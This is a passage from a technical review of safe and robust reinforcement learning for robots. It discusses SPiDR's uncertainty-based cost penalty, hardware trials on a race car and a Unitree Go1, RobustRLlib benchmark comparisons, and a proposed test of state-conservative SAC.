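Such rankings depend on how large each disturbance is. Dynamics mattered most, which is unsurprising because the masses of the arm's links varied from 0.03 to 32 times their normal values and the joint damping from 0.02 to 1,800 times. In another of the developers' tests, a camera-based robot policy kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest image blur.

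### Doing the task without breaking the limits

A robot can complete its task and still damage itself, for example by forcing its joints against their stops. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, address this problem with a separate *cost* for unsafe behaviour. Training maximises the return while keeping the expected total cost below a budget d. Domain randomisation can average the cost over its simulators too, but if reality is worse than the average simulator, a policy that meets the budget in training can exceed it on the robot. They prove that

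C_real(π) ≤ E[ C_sim(π) ] + γ L_C / (1 − γ) · E[ W(p_sim, p_real) ]

Here C is the total discounted cost, L_C is the steepest slope of the expected future cost with respect to the state, and W is the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real next states. The last term resembles the earlier limit on how much a disturbance can reduce the return.

Nobody knows W before running the robot, so SPiDR estimates it from disagreement between simulators. At each step, it passes the same state and action to several simulators with different parameters. It then computes the variance of each coordinate of the next state across their predictions, sums these variances, multiplies the sum by a constant λ and adds the result to the cost. In simulated tests, eight simulators were enough to keep the policies within budget.

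On the rail, simulators with masses of 0.8, 1 and 1.2 kg predict that a full push will add 0.0125, 0.01 and 0.0083 m/s in one step. For a push of 0.5 N, the predictions differ by half as much, so the penalty is a quarter as large, because variance scales with the square of the differences. Training therefore favours gentler pushes. If the motor is off, the predictions are identical and the penalty is zero.

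Simulators can agree and still be wrong. If all three leave out air resistance, the penalty during coasting is still zero, even though the real mass slows down. The safety guarantee requires a penalty at least as large as the effect of the mismatch between simulation and reality. A proof by As, Qu and colleagues shows that a suitable λ achieves this if the mismatch is limited in a certain way, but an engineer can't confirm that condition from simulation alone.

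SPiDR and the state-conservative penalty both simplify the product of displacement and slope by holding one factor constant. The state-conservative penalty uses the same possible displacement ε everywhere and the local slope of the value, while SPiDR uses a local measure of uncertainty about the next state and one slope for the whole state space. SPiDR can therefore account for a hard push being less predictable than coasting, but unlike SC-SAC it requires a list of parameters to vary.

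Hardware trials support SPiDR. On a small race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1, policies trained with ordinary randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it. Each policy had only five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. On the Go1, SPiDR lost about as much reward between simulation and hardware as ordinary randomisation did. RAMU, an earlier robust method with safety constraints, followed commands in only 12% of its Go1 trials and fell in the rest, but it ran with its default settings.

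*RobustRLlib* tests SPiDR and RAMU against ordinary PPO, randomised PPO and ATLA on two more complex simulated robots. All five methods use PPO as their base, with three seeds each. In one task, a Franka arm has to pull a drawer open by more than 30 cm. The 14 test settings go beyond the training ranges for friction, cabinet mass, damping, motor control or delay.

Randomised PPO and SPiDR both had a success rate of 99.6% on the drawer task, but SPiDR stayed within the budget for joint-limit costs in 84% of episodes, compared with 0% for randomised PPO. A benchmark that measured only whether the drawer opened would have missed this difference.

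This doesn't show that SPiDR's uncertainty penalty made the difference. SPiDR's training included the joint-limit cost, whereas randomised PPO had no cost constraint, so its training didn't discourage joint-limit violations. A better comparison would give randomised PPO the same cost budget without the uncertainty penalty. The race car and Go1 trials made that comparison, so they are better evidence for the penalty, although they involved fewer episodes.

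The other task is walking with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. When commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late, the two policies with the highest returns in the main tests stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes. SPiDR had the highest return and survival rate under these delays. It is unclear which delays each method was trained with. A general list of training settings for the G1 includes delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds, but the list for randomised PPO mentions only noisy readings and pushes. The developers matched the number of training interactions across methods, but that count leaves out the eight extra simulations that SPiDR runs at every step.

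### Where state-space regularisation fits in

RobustRLlib's 17 robust algorithms include neither SC-SAC nor the uncertainty set regulariser, so its results can't show whether either would beat domain randomisation, or even ordinary soft actor-critic, under the same conditions.

The benchmark results offer some indirect support for changing the learning rule. ATLA and ATLA-SA trained under normal dynamics, as SC-SAC does, yet their group still gained 5.5 points in tests that mostly altered the dynamics. Protection against changed physics may therefore not require changing the physics in training. The size of the effect is uncertain because both methods had extra training time and ATLA-SA has memory. Both methods also act on false readings rather than on the slope of the value function.

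RORL is the most closely related algorithm in the library, since it smooths both the policy and the critic. Its good results can't be attributed to smoothing, because it has no matched base algorithm for comparison and is missing from the table of gains. It was also trained for 3 million updates on the MuJoCo tasks, while most other offline algorithms were trained for 1 million.

The library would make a direct test fairly easy. It already contains ordinary and randomised soft actor-critic, both trained on the hopper for a million steps, the same number Kuang and colleagues used for SC-SAC. A researcher could add SC-SAC and a version with a simple penalty on large weights, choose ε using only the undisturbed hopper, and limit the randomised version to changes in gravity and body shape. All four policies would then be tested with weaker motors and late commands, neither of which appeared in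 training. If SC-SAC lost fewer points than the version with the weight penalty, that would be evidence that the slope of the value function matters, and not just general restraint on the network. If SC-SAC also lost fewer than the randomised version, its penalty would have protected against these disturbances better than randomisation that left them out.
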